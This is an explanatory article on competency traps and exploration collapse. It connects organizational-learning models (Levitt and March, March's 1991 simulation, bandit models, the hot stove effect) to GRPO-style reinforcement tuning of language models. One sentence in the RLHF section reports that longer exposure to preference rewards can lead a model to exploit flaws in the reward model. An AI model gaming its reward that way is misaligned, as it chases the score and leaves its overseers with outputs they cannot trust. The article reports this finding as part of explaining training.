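# Competency traps and exploration collapse in reinforcement-tuned language models

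## What a competency trap is, and how reinforcement learning tunes a language model

A competency trap is a form of self-limiting learning in which a learner gets good results with an inferior method, keeps practicing it, and so never practices a better method enough to discover that it is better. For example, the staff of an office that has used one software system for years know its shortcuts and work fast in it. When a better system comes out, they try it for a week, do worse than they did with the old one, and go back. Their comparison is accurate for that week, but it reflects their years of practice with the old system as well as the quality of the two systems.

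Levitt and March (1988) also use software as their example in *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organizations learn from experience. They define a competency trap as a situation in which an organization does well with an inferior procedure and so keeps practising it, gaining too little experience with a better procedure "to make it rewarding to use". In their account, an organization learns at two levels, finding out which procedures to use and getting better at the ones it uses. Trial and error would tend to find the best procedure if each had a fixed quality, but because skill grows with use, the results of a trial reflect past practice as well as the procedure's potential.

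A learning curve shows how large the effect can be. Levitt and March report that the labour cost of building an airframe fell with the number already built, roughly as C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a), where n is the number of airframes and a is a constant. Suppose a is 0.3, and the first unit costs 100 with an old method and 80 with a new one. After a hundred units, the old method costs about 25 per unit. The new method is cheaper at every equal level of practice, but it takes nearly fifty units to reach 25, so a manager who compares the two after only five or ten units of the new method will drop it.

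Specialization helps when the chosen procedure has the highest potential, so not every old habit is a trap. Levitt and March expect a new procedure to replace the status quo when it is much better. Switching quickly among procedures based on early results raises the risk of a trap, while learning a new procedure quickly lowers it. Levitt and March also name the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as society-wide traps, but they don't measure how much better the alternatives would have been.

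March later framed the problem in terms of exploration, which means trying alternatives whose value is unknown, and exploitation, which means using and refining what already works. Researchers use the same terms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system changes its behaviour according to rewards. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, call balancing the two the core challenge of their field. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites March in a discussion of AI agents that follow a company's stored procedures, and raises the possibility that a company with many such procedures will fall into a competency trap. That trap would lie in the company's stored procedures, whereas with reinforcement learning it might lie in the language model itself.

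### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then samples one at random according to those probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers to a prompt, called a policy in reinforcement learning. The base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning, gets some problems right some of the time. Training shifts its probability toward answers that receive a reward.

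In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker program determines the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final number in a marked box. The checker extracts that number and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward usually doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

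A training step starts with a prompt. The training program samples a group of answers, called rollouts, from the current model and runs the checker on each. It then computes each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better that rollout scored than the average answer to the same prompt. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, the formula is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

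If two of eight rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update also reinforces any pointless steps in a right answer.

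Repeating the same step can change a model a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

How much a prompt contributes to the update depends on how much the rewards for its rollouts vary. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the right answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. For a group of eight, the values are as follows.

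| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Standard deviation (scale of the update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 |

(A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so that two right answers in eight would get +0.75 each and the six wrong ones −0.25.)

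In the top and bottom rows, where all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt produces no update. The formula then divides zero by zero, which training programs treat as zero. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong answers.

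Uniform groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is uniform with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of eight is uniform 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 44% of prompts would give no update at that group size. This figure describes only one model at one moment. In their simulation with 6,000 one-parameter stand-ins for prompts, the share of uniform groups rose toward 100% during training because more and more prompts produced only correct rollouts.

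A correct rollout is strongly reinforced when all the others in its group fail, and not at all when they all succeed. Suppose seven rollouts reach the right answer by a clumsy method and the eighth by a method that would also work on harder problems. All eight earn a reward of 1 and have an advantage of zero, so the update does not favor the better method. Training of this kind is also on-policy, meaning that it learns only from samples the current model has generated (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*), so it cannot directly reinforce a method absent from the rollouts. In practice, Lambert notes, the samples often come from a slightly older copy of the model, because generation and updating run in parallel. Repeated updates can also concentrate probability on one of several equally rewarded answers, for mathematical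 reasons that need separate treatment.

### Human preferences and the KL penalty

Many prompts have no answer that a program could check. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where a good response has to be clear, accurate and helpful. For such prompts, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the program's check with a score from a second model, called a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict which one people prefer. The score is a matter of degree, so two correct explanations can receive different rewards, and training reinforces whatever style the reward model scores highly. Developers often use both kinds of reward on the same model. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and reward models for general ones. It used the preference rewards only in the last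 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because it had found that longer exposure to them can lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward to guard against that kind of over-optimization. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model (typically the model at the start of this training), multiplied by a coefficient. A high coefficient keeps the policy close to the reference.

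RLVR often runs with a weak penalty or none. *DAPO* drops it, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. DeepSeek kept it, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Such a weak penalty does little to protect variety. If the reference model gives two correct answers a probability of one half each, and training moves all the probability onto one of them, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. At DeepSeek's coefficient, the penalty is about 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

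### Entropy, solution modes and coverage

"Loss of diversity" can mean at least three things in this literature, and writers often run them together.

Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. At one position, it is the sum of −p × log p over all possible tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1. Cui and colleagues average this over all positions and prompts in a batch. Entropy collapse means that this average falls to near zero during training. The measure takes little compute, and it registers any variation, including a choice between "so" and "thus".

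Counting distinct correct solutions requires a rule for when two answers differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where the checker supplies that rule. In a graph-colouring puzzle, where linked points must have different colours, each valid colouring is a solution mode. In a number game where the player must reach a target by arithmetic, each different calculation that reaches the target is a mode. Mode collapse happens when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few modes even though others are as good.

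Counting the distinct correct answers in a batch of samples is a misleading measure of diversity, because a more accurate model has more correct answers to count. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, with its correct answers split evenly between two modes. Eight samples then contain correct answers from 1.14 modes on average. After training, the model is right 90% of the time, with 95% of its correct answers in one mode, and the average rises to 1.31. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore measure the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes. This equals one minus the sum of the squares of each mode's share of the correct answers. In this example it falls from 0.50 to about 0.10.

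Coverage is the share of a set of problems that a model can solve at all, given several tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it can overstate a model's ability in mathematics, because a wrong argument sometimes produces the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore checked a subset of the solutions by hand.

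A toy example shows how the three differ. One problem is to colour two linked dots, one red and the other blue, which has two solutions. Another is a hard sum with one right answer. Every response is a hundred tokens long.

- The wordy model always colours the left dot red, but at fifty positions it picks between two equally good words. It gets the sum right one time in ten.
- The forked model has fixed wording, except for one token that settles the colouring by an even chance. It always gives the same wrong sum.
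- The terse model has fixed wording and always colours the left dot red. One uncertain token makes its sum right one time in ten.

| Model | Mean token entropy | Chance that two correct colourings differ | pass@32 over both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | 0.35 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Forked | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Terse | 0.002 | 0 | 0.98 |

The wordy model has over a hundred times the entropy of the terse one but no more solutions or coverage. The forked model still produces both colourings with an entropy near zero, but it no longer solves the sum. A fall in one of these three quantities during training is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

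### Premature convergence

A policy converges when further training barely changes it. Convergence is harmless if the policy has settled on the best answers available, just as a firm is not harmed by specializing in the best procedure. It is premature if better answers or methods are possible but appear too rarely in the policy's rollouts for training to make them more likely. Exploration collapse occurs when rollouts lose, during training, the variety that could lead to further improvement.

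Convergence and collapse are hard to tell apart from inside a training run. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training AI research agents, separates the two by diagnosing entropy collapse only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. This test is stricter than watching entropy alone, but a policy that had already reached the best attainable reward would also show falling entropy and a flat reward. Stronger evidence of collapse requires a comparison, for instance with a second run that starts from the same base model, keeps more variety and reaches a higher reward.

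A firm can get stuck with its old software, and a language model can get stuck with its early answers. The two cases share a mechanism, rather than just a resemblance, only if both fit the definition of a competency trap. In a competency trap, practice with a method improves its results, and lack of practice holds a better method back. Mode collapse among equally good answers does not meet that definition by itself, because no inferior method has prevailed over a better one.

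## Simulated organizations: March's 1991 model and its successors

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built the best-known formal model of an organization that stops exploring too soon. Its simulated members copy the organization's official beliefs, and the organization revises those beliefs to match its members', until they all agree, often before they have found the truth. The members never practise anything, so this is not a model of the competency trap, though it is easily mistaken for one. The paper also contains a second model, about competition, and later researchers have rebuilt, corrected and extended the first.

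### The mutual-learning model

Reality in the model is a list of 30 facts, which March calls dimensions. Each has the value 1 or −1, with equal probability. One dimension might stand for whether customers care more about price (1) or durability (−1). Each of the organization's 50 members starts with a random belief of 1, −1, or 0 (no opinion) about each dimension. The organizational code is the organization's shared set of beliefs, like those written into rules and training manuals, and it starts at 0 on every dimension.

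Two things then happen in every period.

1. Members learn from the code. Where the code holds 1 or −1 and a member believes something else, the member switches to the code's belief with probability p1, the socialization rate. Where the code holds 0, members keep the beliefs they have.
2. The code learns from the best-informed members. The program finds the members whose beliefs fit reality better than the code does (the superior group) and takes the majority view among them on each dimension. If the code differs from that view, it changes with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k. Here p2 is the code's learning rate, and k is the number of superior members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it.

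Suppose the code holds −1 on price versus durability, and that four of the five superior members believe 1 and one believes −1, so k = 3. With p2 = 0.5, the code stays the same with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and changes with probability 0.875. If three members believed 1 and two believed −1, k would be 1 and the probability of change would be only 0.5.

March ran each setting 80 times and averaged the results. He defines knowledge as the share of reality that the beliefs represent correctly, but says that members start with no knowledge on average, although a third of their beliefs are right. These statements are consistent if wrong beliefs count against right ones. Rodan (2005), who had March's original program, scores beliefs this way in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, averaging +1 for each right belief, −1 for each wrong one, and 0 for no opinion. A score of 0 then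 means no better than guessing.

The first period shows how the organization can learn by pooling its members' beliefs. By Rodan's score, about 23 of the 50 members start out ahead of the code. On average, each of them is right on 12 dimensions, wrong on 8 and has no opinion on the other 10. But they make different mistakes, so the majority view among them is right on about 22 dimensions and wrong on five or six. The majority view therefore scores more than 0.5, while the best single founder would typically score about 0.33. Pooling alone takes the code past every founder, so Rodan's claim that without experimentation an organization can never know more than its best founding member can't be true of March's model.

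### Why slow socialization ends with more knowledge

Every run ends with the members and the code sharing the same beliefs, which may be inaccurate. Each update removes a difference between a member and the code, and once no differences remain, no member can outscore the code and the beliefs stop changing.

Higher learning rates bring this end state sooner. March found that slow socialization leads to more knowledge in the end, and that the best combination by far is a fast-learning code with slow-learning members. An individual member benefits from adopting the code's beliefs quickly, because the code is closer to reality than the average member is. But it harms the organization, since the code can improve only by learning from people who differ from it. A member who disagrees with a settled code has a 1% chance of still disagreeing after two periods if p1 = 0.9, but a 35% chance after ten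 periods if p1 = 0.1.

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced reality to a single dimension, which makes the result simple enough to prove. Suppose the code is wrong and only one member is right. In each period, one of three things happens:

- The code adopts the dissenter's belief, with probability p2, and everyone eventually comes to share it.
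- The code stays wrong and the dissenter gives in, with probability p1 × (1 − p2). The correct belief is then gone for good.
- Neither changes, and the next period is a repeat of this one.

The chance that the truth wins is therefore p2 ÷ (p1 + p2 − p1p2), which gives the following values.

| Socialization rate p1 | Code learning rate p2 = 0.1 | p2 = 0.5 | p2 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
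| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

As Jo points out, fast socialization makes a permanently wrong outcome more likely when the code is wrong, but when the code is right, it only speeds up an outcome in which everyone ends up right anyway.

In this small model, a faster-learning code always helps, but March found that when socialization was fast, a slow-learning code ended with more knowledge. The difference probably comes from the number of dimensions. When there is only one, a superior member must be right about it, but when there are 30, a member can be superior overall and still be wrong on many of them. A fast-learning code takes over some of those errors, and fast-learning members then adopt them before anyone can correct them.

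March also divided the members into fast learners (socialization rate p1 = 0.9) and slow learners (p1 = 0.1). For any average rate, the mixed organization ended with more knowledge than one whose members all learned at that average. Jo's formula for two correct dissenters shows why. With p2 = 0.5, the correct belief prevails 76% of the time if both dissenters have p1 = 0.5, and 91% of the time if one has p1 = 0.9 and the other 0.1. The correct belief is lost only when both have abandoned it, and the slow learner can keep it for a long time.

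The slow learners' deviations do the most to improve the code, but in period 20 the fast learners know more than the slow ones. March notes that members have no obvious reason to learn slowly while others learn fast, so an organization that lets them choose may not end up with a good mix.

### Turnover and a changing world

Hiring is another source of variety. In March's next set of runs, each member leaves with probability p3 per period, and a recruit with random beliefs replaces them. Moderate turnover raised the code's knowledge in period 20 when socialization was fast, but turnover lowered it when socialization was slow, because members left before they had learned much.

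Recruits know less than the veterans they replace, but nearly all of what the veterans know is already in the code. Recruits can improve the code because they disagree with it on many points and are occasionally right where it is wrong. March warns that this benefit would be much smaller if the organization hired people whose beliefs already matched the code. Turnover also lowers the average knowledge of the members, even when it improves the code.

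Rodan ran the model for 200 periods to find the best amount of turnover. In an unchanging world, it was about 1% per period, or one departure every two periods in an organization of 50. The best rate there raised knowledge by 8% on average over no turnover, compared with 42% in a changing world. Rodan also found that March's advice to socialize slowly fails when turnover is high. Fast socialization did better above about 3% turnover per period in an unchanging world, and above 10% in a changing one. Slow socialization helps by preserving variety, so it loses its advantage once enough new variety arrives from outside.

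March modelled a changing world by letting each dimension of reality flip with probability p4 = 0.02 per period, or about three flips every five periods. Both learning rates were 0.5. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while, then fell to the level of chance and fluctuated around it. By then everyone agreed with the code, so nobody could outscore it, however much reality had changed. With turnover of p3 = 0.1, or about five recruits per period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout.

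Jo solved a version of March's model with turbulence and a single member. With both learning rates at 0.5, the best turnover rate is 14% per period when reality has a 2% chance of being redrawn, and 26% when the chance is 10%. Even at the best turnover rate, the member tends to know less when reality changes more often.

### Rewards and practice are missing from the simulation

March writes that in the mutual-learning model, "neither the individuals nor the organizations experience reality." No member tries a method, receives a reward or improves through repetition. The program identifies the superior members by comparing beliefs with reality, and members only copy beliefs.

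So the problem in the simulation is premature agreement, not a competency trap in the sense of an inferior method that wins because people have practised it more. Jo's dissenter gives in because the dissenter learns the code's wrong belief before the code can learn the correct one, not because the wrong belief has produced better results.

March's 1991 paper discusses the competency trap only in the prose before the model. There March cites his earlier work with Herriott and Levinthal, which used a different kind of model, in which learners repeat what has worked. The 1991 simulation itself does not demonstrate that success breeds rigidity.

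The simulation also assumes that the organization can tell who knows most. Rodan relaxed this assumption by sometimes using length of service to choose the people who shape the code. In an unchanging world, this did little harm as long as performance still had some weight in the choice, because long-serving members had absorbed more of a good code. In a changing world, learning fell steadily as seniority was given more weight. The organization learned nothing when seniority was the only criterion.

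### Competition for first place

March's second model leaves out the learning process and includes only one of its common effects: knowledge makes performance better on average and more predictable. An organization competes with N rivals, and only the best result wins. Each rival's result is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An organization whose result came from the same distribution would win with probability 1 ÷ (N + 1).

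One hypothetical organization is steady, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is better on average and more reliable than its rivals. Another is erratic, with a variance of 2, and worse on average, with a mean of −0.25. Their chances of coming first are as follows.

| Number of rivals | An organization like the rivals | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 44% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.4% | 12.1% |
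| 100 | 1.0% | 0.06% | 3.1% |

The organization with the higher mean is the favourite against a single rival, whatever the variances, but it takes an extreme result to beat a hundred rivals. The best of a hundred ordinary rivals typically scores about 2.5, which is four standard deviations above the steady organization's mean but only two above the erratic one's. March shows that the mean matters less as N grows, and in the limit not at all.

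March applies this to standardized work and information technology, which may improve reliability more than average performance. Several independent projects can likewise have a better chance of producing the winner than one well-coordinated project, although their average result is worse. If organizations can choose how much risk to take, the weaker ones have reason to gamble, and their stronger rivals then have to follow. He sees this as counteracting the tendency of experience to eliminate exploration.

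The argument holds only where rank matters. An organization rewarded for its average output gains nothing from higher variance, and higher variance harms an organization that mainly needs to avoid coming last.

### Rebuilding the model from its description

March gave his results as graphs and did not publish his program. Mitomi, in *R program of March's (1991) mutual learning model*, calls the model "vaguely formulated" because the paper uses so little mathematical notation. For example, the paper is unclear about how to count members with no opinion. Suppose two of them join the five superior members in the earlier example. March's footnote, read literally, counts them as differing from the code, which raises k from 3 to 5 and the chance of a change from 0.875 to 0.97. Rodan's formula leaves them out, so the chance stays at 0.875. Rodan's reading is probably right, because he had the original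 program and reproduced March's basic results with it, but a reader couldn't know that from the paper alone.

Mitomi and Takahashi (2015), in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, used the rebuilt program to examine the lowest and highest socialization rates, which March had left out. They found that knowledge is highest at an intermediate rate, because very slow learning often leaves the organization locked in, and that the organization reaches this high level before equilibrium.

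The first-period arithmetic suggests how very slow learning by members could cause a lock-in. The majority view of the better-informed founders is more accurate than even the best single founder, so a fast-learning code soon outscores everyone and has nobody left to learn from. It can improve again only after some member outscores it by adopting enough of its correct beliefs while keeping a few correct ones of their own. If members rarely learn from the code, that takes a very long time.

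In another rebuilt version of the model, the main result depends on what members know at the start. In March's runs, a third of the members' initial beliefs are right, a third are wrong and a third are neutral. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, raised the share of wrong beliefs. When members started out knowing very little, fast socialization produced more knowledge in the end than slow socialization. A plausible reason is that resisting the code helps little when most of the beliefs members would keep are false. Chanda and colleagues conclude that either exploration or exploitation is the better focus, depending on members' initial knowledge, and they reject the common idea that an intermediate amount of exploration is best. This is hard to reconcile with Mitomi and Takahashi's result, unless the two findings concern different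 parts of the range.

Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, argues that rebuilding a model from its published description is a better check than reading the author's program. Someone who reads the program first tends to interpret any ambiguous sentence in the description as meaning whatever the program does, whereas someone who works from the text discovers the ambiguity when their graphs don't match the published ones. But a perfect match shows only that the description and the program agree. Judging whether the model's assumptions resemble a real organization requires knowledge of organizations.

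Chanda and colleagues defend simulation by noting that nobody can rerun a real organization with one feature removed. A simulation can be rerun that way, so it can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a result and find the conditions under which the result reverses. It can't show which of those conditions hold in a real firm. None of these papers measures how often real employees conform to the official view or how many weeks make up a "period", so Rodan's 1% turnover is no guide to staffing.

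### Learning from colleagues and in subgroups

In March's model, members influence each other only through the code, whereas real colleagues also talk to each other. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) lets members learn directly from one another and gives each a location, so that some colleagues are near and others far away. It also adds tacit knowledge, which people can pass on in person but can't write down. According to Chanda and colleagues' summary, contact with distant colleagues became redundant where the code already carried knowledge between them.

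In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed March's organizational code. Members belong to groups of seven. On each of 100 dimensions, a member adopts the majority belief among better-performing contacts with probability 0.3. The task is also harder than March's. Beliefs come in blocks of five, and a block earns five points if all five beliefs are right and otherwise earns nothing.

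Fang and colleagues then replaced a share of the links within groups with random links to anyone in the organization. The long-run result was best when about 10% of the links were replaced, and it declined as the share rose toward 100%. When they linked everyone to everyone, the average score was only 36.7 out of 100. Variety, measured by how much pairs of members disagreed, disappeared much faster in the well-connected organizations.

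Total isolation preserves variety well, but it scored even worse, averaging close to zero. The scoring rule explains much of this. A random block of five beliefs has a 1 in 243 chance of being entirely right, so in about 56% of isolated groups of seven, nobody starts with a correct block. All seven members then score zero and have no better performer to learn from. Variety in other groups doesn't help them, because good ideas can't spread between isolated groups.

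Like slow socialization, this remedy delays agreement. But subgroups let people learn quickly from their immediate colleagues while the organization as a whole converges slowly, so no one has to learn slowly for the benefit of the others.

### Exploration when the world keeps changing

March's turbulence runs seem to suggest that a changing world calls for more exploration. *Chasing a Moving Target* (Posen and Levinthal, 2012) disputes this. Change makes existing knowledge less valuable, but also new knowledge, which will soon be out of date too. In some conditions, the better response to change is to focus on exploiting what the organization already knows.

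The model behind this argument is a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. An organization chooses among ten options in every period and, unlike the members in March's model, observes reality directly by seeing whether its choice succeeds. It keeps an estimate of each option's chance of success and usually picks one with a high estimate. A setting called search intensity determines how often it picks something else. If two options have estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, the organization picks the first about seven times as often as the second at an intensity of 0.5, and not quite three times as often at an intensity of 1. In a turbulent world, a shock may occur in any period, and each option then has a 50% chance of getting new odds.

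At the highest turbulence that Posen and Levinthal studied, the chance of a shock is 32% per period, so an option keeps its odds for about six periods on average, which is too short to try all ten options once.

LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, ran the model again. Posen and Levinthal had stopped after 500 periods and reported that the best search intensity first rises with turbulence and then falls. After 5,000 periods, LiCalzi and Marchiori found that it simply falls as turbulence rises, leaving aside the case of no turbulence at all. This strengthens the case against exploring more whenever the world changes. (Chanda and colleagues describe the best setting for a stable world as a 50:50 mix of exploration and exploitation. That setting is an intensity of about 0.5, at which the organization switches options in 18% of periods after 500 periods, so it is far from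 an even mix.)

LiCalzi and Marchiori object mainly to how Posen and Levinthal's organization uses its memory. It averages every past result for an option, so after a hundred trials one more result barely changes the estimate, even if a shock has just made the first ninety irrelevant. In the long run, it performed poorly when shocks were rare and close to random choice when they were frequent. LiCalzi and Marchiori's organization compares the older and newer halves of its record for the option it is using. The more the halves differ, the more likely it is to delete the older half and start afresh on options it hasn't tried lately. This version performed much better at every level of turbulence above zero.

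That result also suggests that part of the benefit of turnover in a turbulent environment may come from forgetting, because departing veterans take outdated beliefs with them. March credits the recruits' diversity, but his runs don't separate the two effects.

*Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) extends the question from one organization to an industry of 100 simulated firms. Each firm is defined by 48 yes-or-no decisions whose payoffs depend on one another, and the simulation runs for 400 rounds. A firm first tries changing one decision at a time and keeps any improvement. It looks to other firms only when no single change helps. In one version, it copies part of the best performer among ten neighbours. In another, it consults a shared catalogue of practices that several leading firms have in common, works out how well up to ten of them would perform in its own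 case, and adopts the best.

Copying the best neighbour reduced the diversity of the industry by 0.140 in the second half of the run, while choosing from the catalogue reduced it by only 0.060. The two versions differ both in where ideas come from and in how firms evaluate them, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. But learning from others can evidently reduce diversity more slowly than copying the best neighbour does. Diversity also greatly improved the best result that any firm found. Making the firms nearly identical at the start lowered that result by about thirteen times as much as filling the catalogue from random firms instead of top performers.

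At round 200, Almirall and Tucci changed the payoffs. On average, this disruption raised the best result found in industries of similar firms and lowered it in diverse ones. The similar firms had run out of improvements, and the new payoffs gave them more to find, although this gain disappeared in some runs where firms could make very few changes. The diverse industries had built up a useful catalogue of practices, which the disruption made less useful. Even so, a diverse industry that went through a complete disruption finished above a uniform one that had none. Even after a complete disruption, fewer than one in twelve of the catalogue's practices lost support among the leading firms, although the old practices were now a poor guide to what would work.

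## Models of a single learner that repeats what has worked

A competency trap needs a learner that chooses methods by their results and gets better at the ones it uses. The members in March's 1991 simulation do neither. Posen and Levinthal's organization chooses by results, but its options don't improve with use. Herriott, Levinthal and March had already combined the two kinds of learning in 1985, in work that March drew on in two later papers.

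### The practice loop

Levitt and March describe a loop in which practicing a method raises skill at it, skill improves results, and good results lead to more use of the method. A small calculation shows when this loop ends in a competency trap.

Suppose an office does ten jobs per round and has two methods. The old one yields 50 per job at first and approaches a ceiling of 60 with practice. The new one starts at 30 and approaches 90. Each job done with a method closes 5% of the remaining distance to its ceiling, so after n jobs the yields are:

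- old method: 60 − 10 × 0.95^n
- new method: 90 − 60 × 0.95^n

The office starts with five jobs on each method. After each round, it compares the two yields and shifts jobs to the method that did better. In the table, a cautious office shifts one job per round and a quick office shifts two. Each round's yields depend on the skill the office had when the round began.

| Round | Cautious: jobs (old / new) | Cautious: yield (old / new) | Quick: jobs (old / new) | Quick: yield (old / new) |
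|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 5 | 50 / 30 | 5 / 5 | 50 / 30 |
| 2 | 6 / 4 | 52 / 44 | 7 / 3 | 52 / 44 |
| 3 | 7 / 3 | 54 / 52 | 9 / 1 | 55 / 50 |
| 4 | 8 / 2 | 56 / 58 | 10 / 0 | 57 / not used |
| 5 | 7 / 3 | 57 / 61 | 10 / 0 | 58 / not used |

In the cautious office, the new method pulls ahead in round 4, after twelve jobs of practice. By round 12, the office uses it for every job and gets about 87 per job. The quick office stops using the new method after nine jobs of practice, three short of the number it needed, and can never get more than 60 per job. It made no mistake in any of its comparisons, since the old method was doing better each time.

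The two offices differ only in how fast they switch, and Levitt and March, citing the 1985 work, warn of the risk of switching quickly. Learning the new method faster makes an office more likely to keep it. If each job closes 10% of the new method's distance to its ceiling, the method yields 55 against 52 in round 2, and even the quick office keeps it. The quick office also keeps a much better new method, one with a ceiling of 150, which yields 57 in round 2 at the original 5% rate.

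Small chance differences at the start can decide the outcome. If the quick office happens to begin with six jobs on the new method instead of five, the new method scores higher in the third comparison, by less than a tenth of a point, and the office eventually uses it for everything. Levitt and March write that competency traps "convert almost chance actions based on small differences into stable arrangements". They therefore doubt that the efficiency of a practice explains why an organization uses it.

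In machine learning, *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) calls an option "rested" if its expected reward depends on how many times the learner has chosen it, and "rising" if that reward never falls with use and each further use adds less than the one before. Both of the office's methods meet both definitions. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) contrasts rising options with "rotting" ones, which get worse with use. A rested option does not change while it is unused, so the quick office will learn nothing about the new method by waiting.

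### The hot stove effect

The office chose badly even though its results were exact. When results depend partly on luck, a learner can also abandon a good option that needs no practice. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect. The name comes from a story about a cat that jumped on a hot stove and would then never jump even on a cold one (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

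Suppose a firm tries a new supplier. Each order either saves £10,000 or costs £10,000 extra compared with the usual supplier, with equal probability, so the two suppliers are equally good on average. The firm places a second order only if the first one saved money. It ends up with one of three estimates of what the new supplier saves per order.

| First order | Second order | Probability | Firm's estimate |
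|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | none | 1/2 | −£10,000 |
| Good | Bad | 1/4 | £0 |
| Good | Good | 1/4 | +£10,000 |

The average estimate is −£2,500, although the true value is zero. Half of the firms that overrate the supplier after one order discover their error with the next, but the firms that underrate it stop ordering and so never discover theirs.

More patience helps less than one might expect. If firms kept ordering for as long as their running average wasn't negative, only 25% would still be with the new supplier after ten orders, and 8% after a hundred. Even if the new supplier were better than the usual one, with 60% of orders going well and an average saving of £2,000, two-thirds of firms would eventually drop it, most of them after a bad start.

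Denrell and March conclude that learners of this kind become biased against both risky and new options. A risky option is more likely to look bad by chance. A new one often looks bad at first because the learner has no skill with it yet, and the hot stove effect can then make the learner abandon it before practice improves the results. An organization that learns this way would look cautious and conservative from outside, even if nobody in it disliked risk or change.

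A learner can also come to underestimate an option by sampling it less after a bad start, even if it never avoids the option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that draws two results from an option with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive and one more if not, then averages all the results. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero. The bias arises because ten new draws shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one new draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation and disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling the option.

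Most learners can underestimate an option even when they give small samples appropriately little weight. Denrell shows this with Bayesian learners, who start with a correct view of how good such options usually are and weigh the evidence accordingly. They all know that only half of such options have a negative mean, yet 53.4% end with a negative belief when the results have a variance of 1, and 57.7% when it is 5. Their beliefs are still right on average, because many mild underestimates balance a smaller number of large overestimates. Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, prove that systematic errors of judgment can arise even when people process the evidence perfectly and know how they came to have it.

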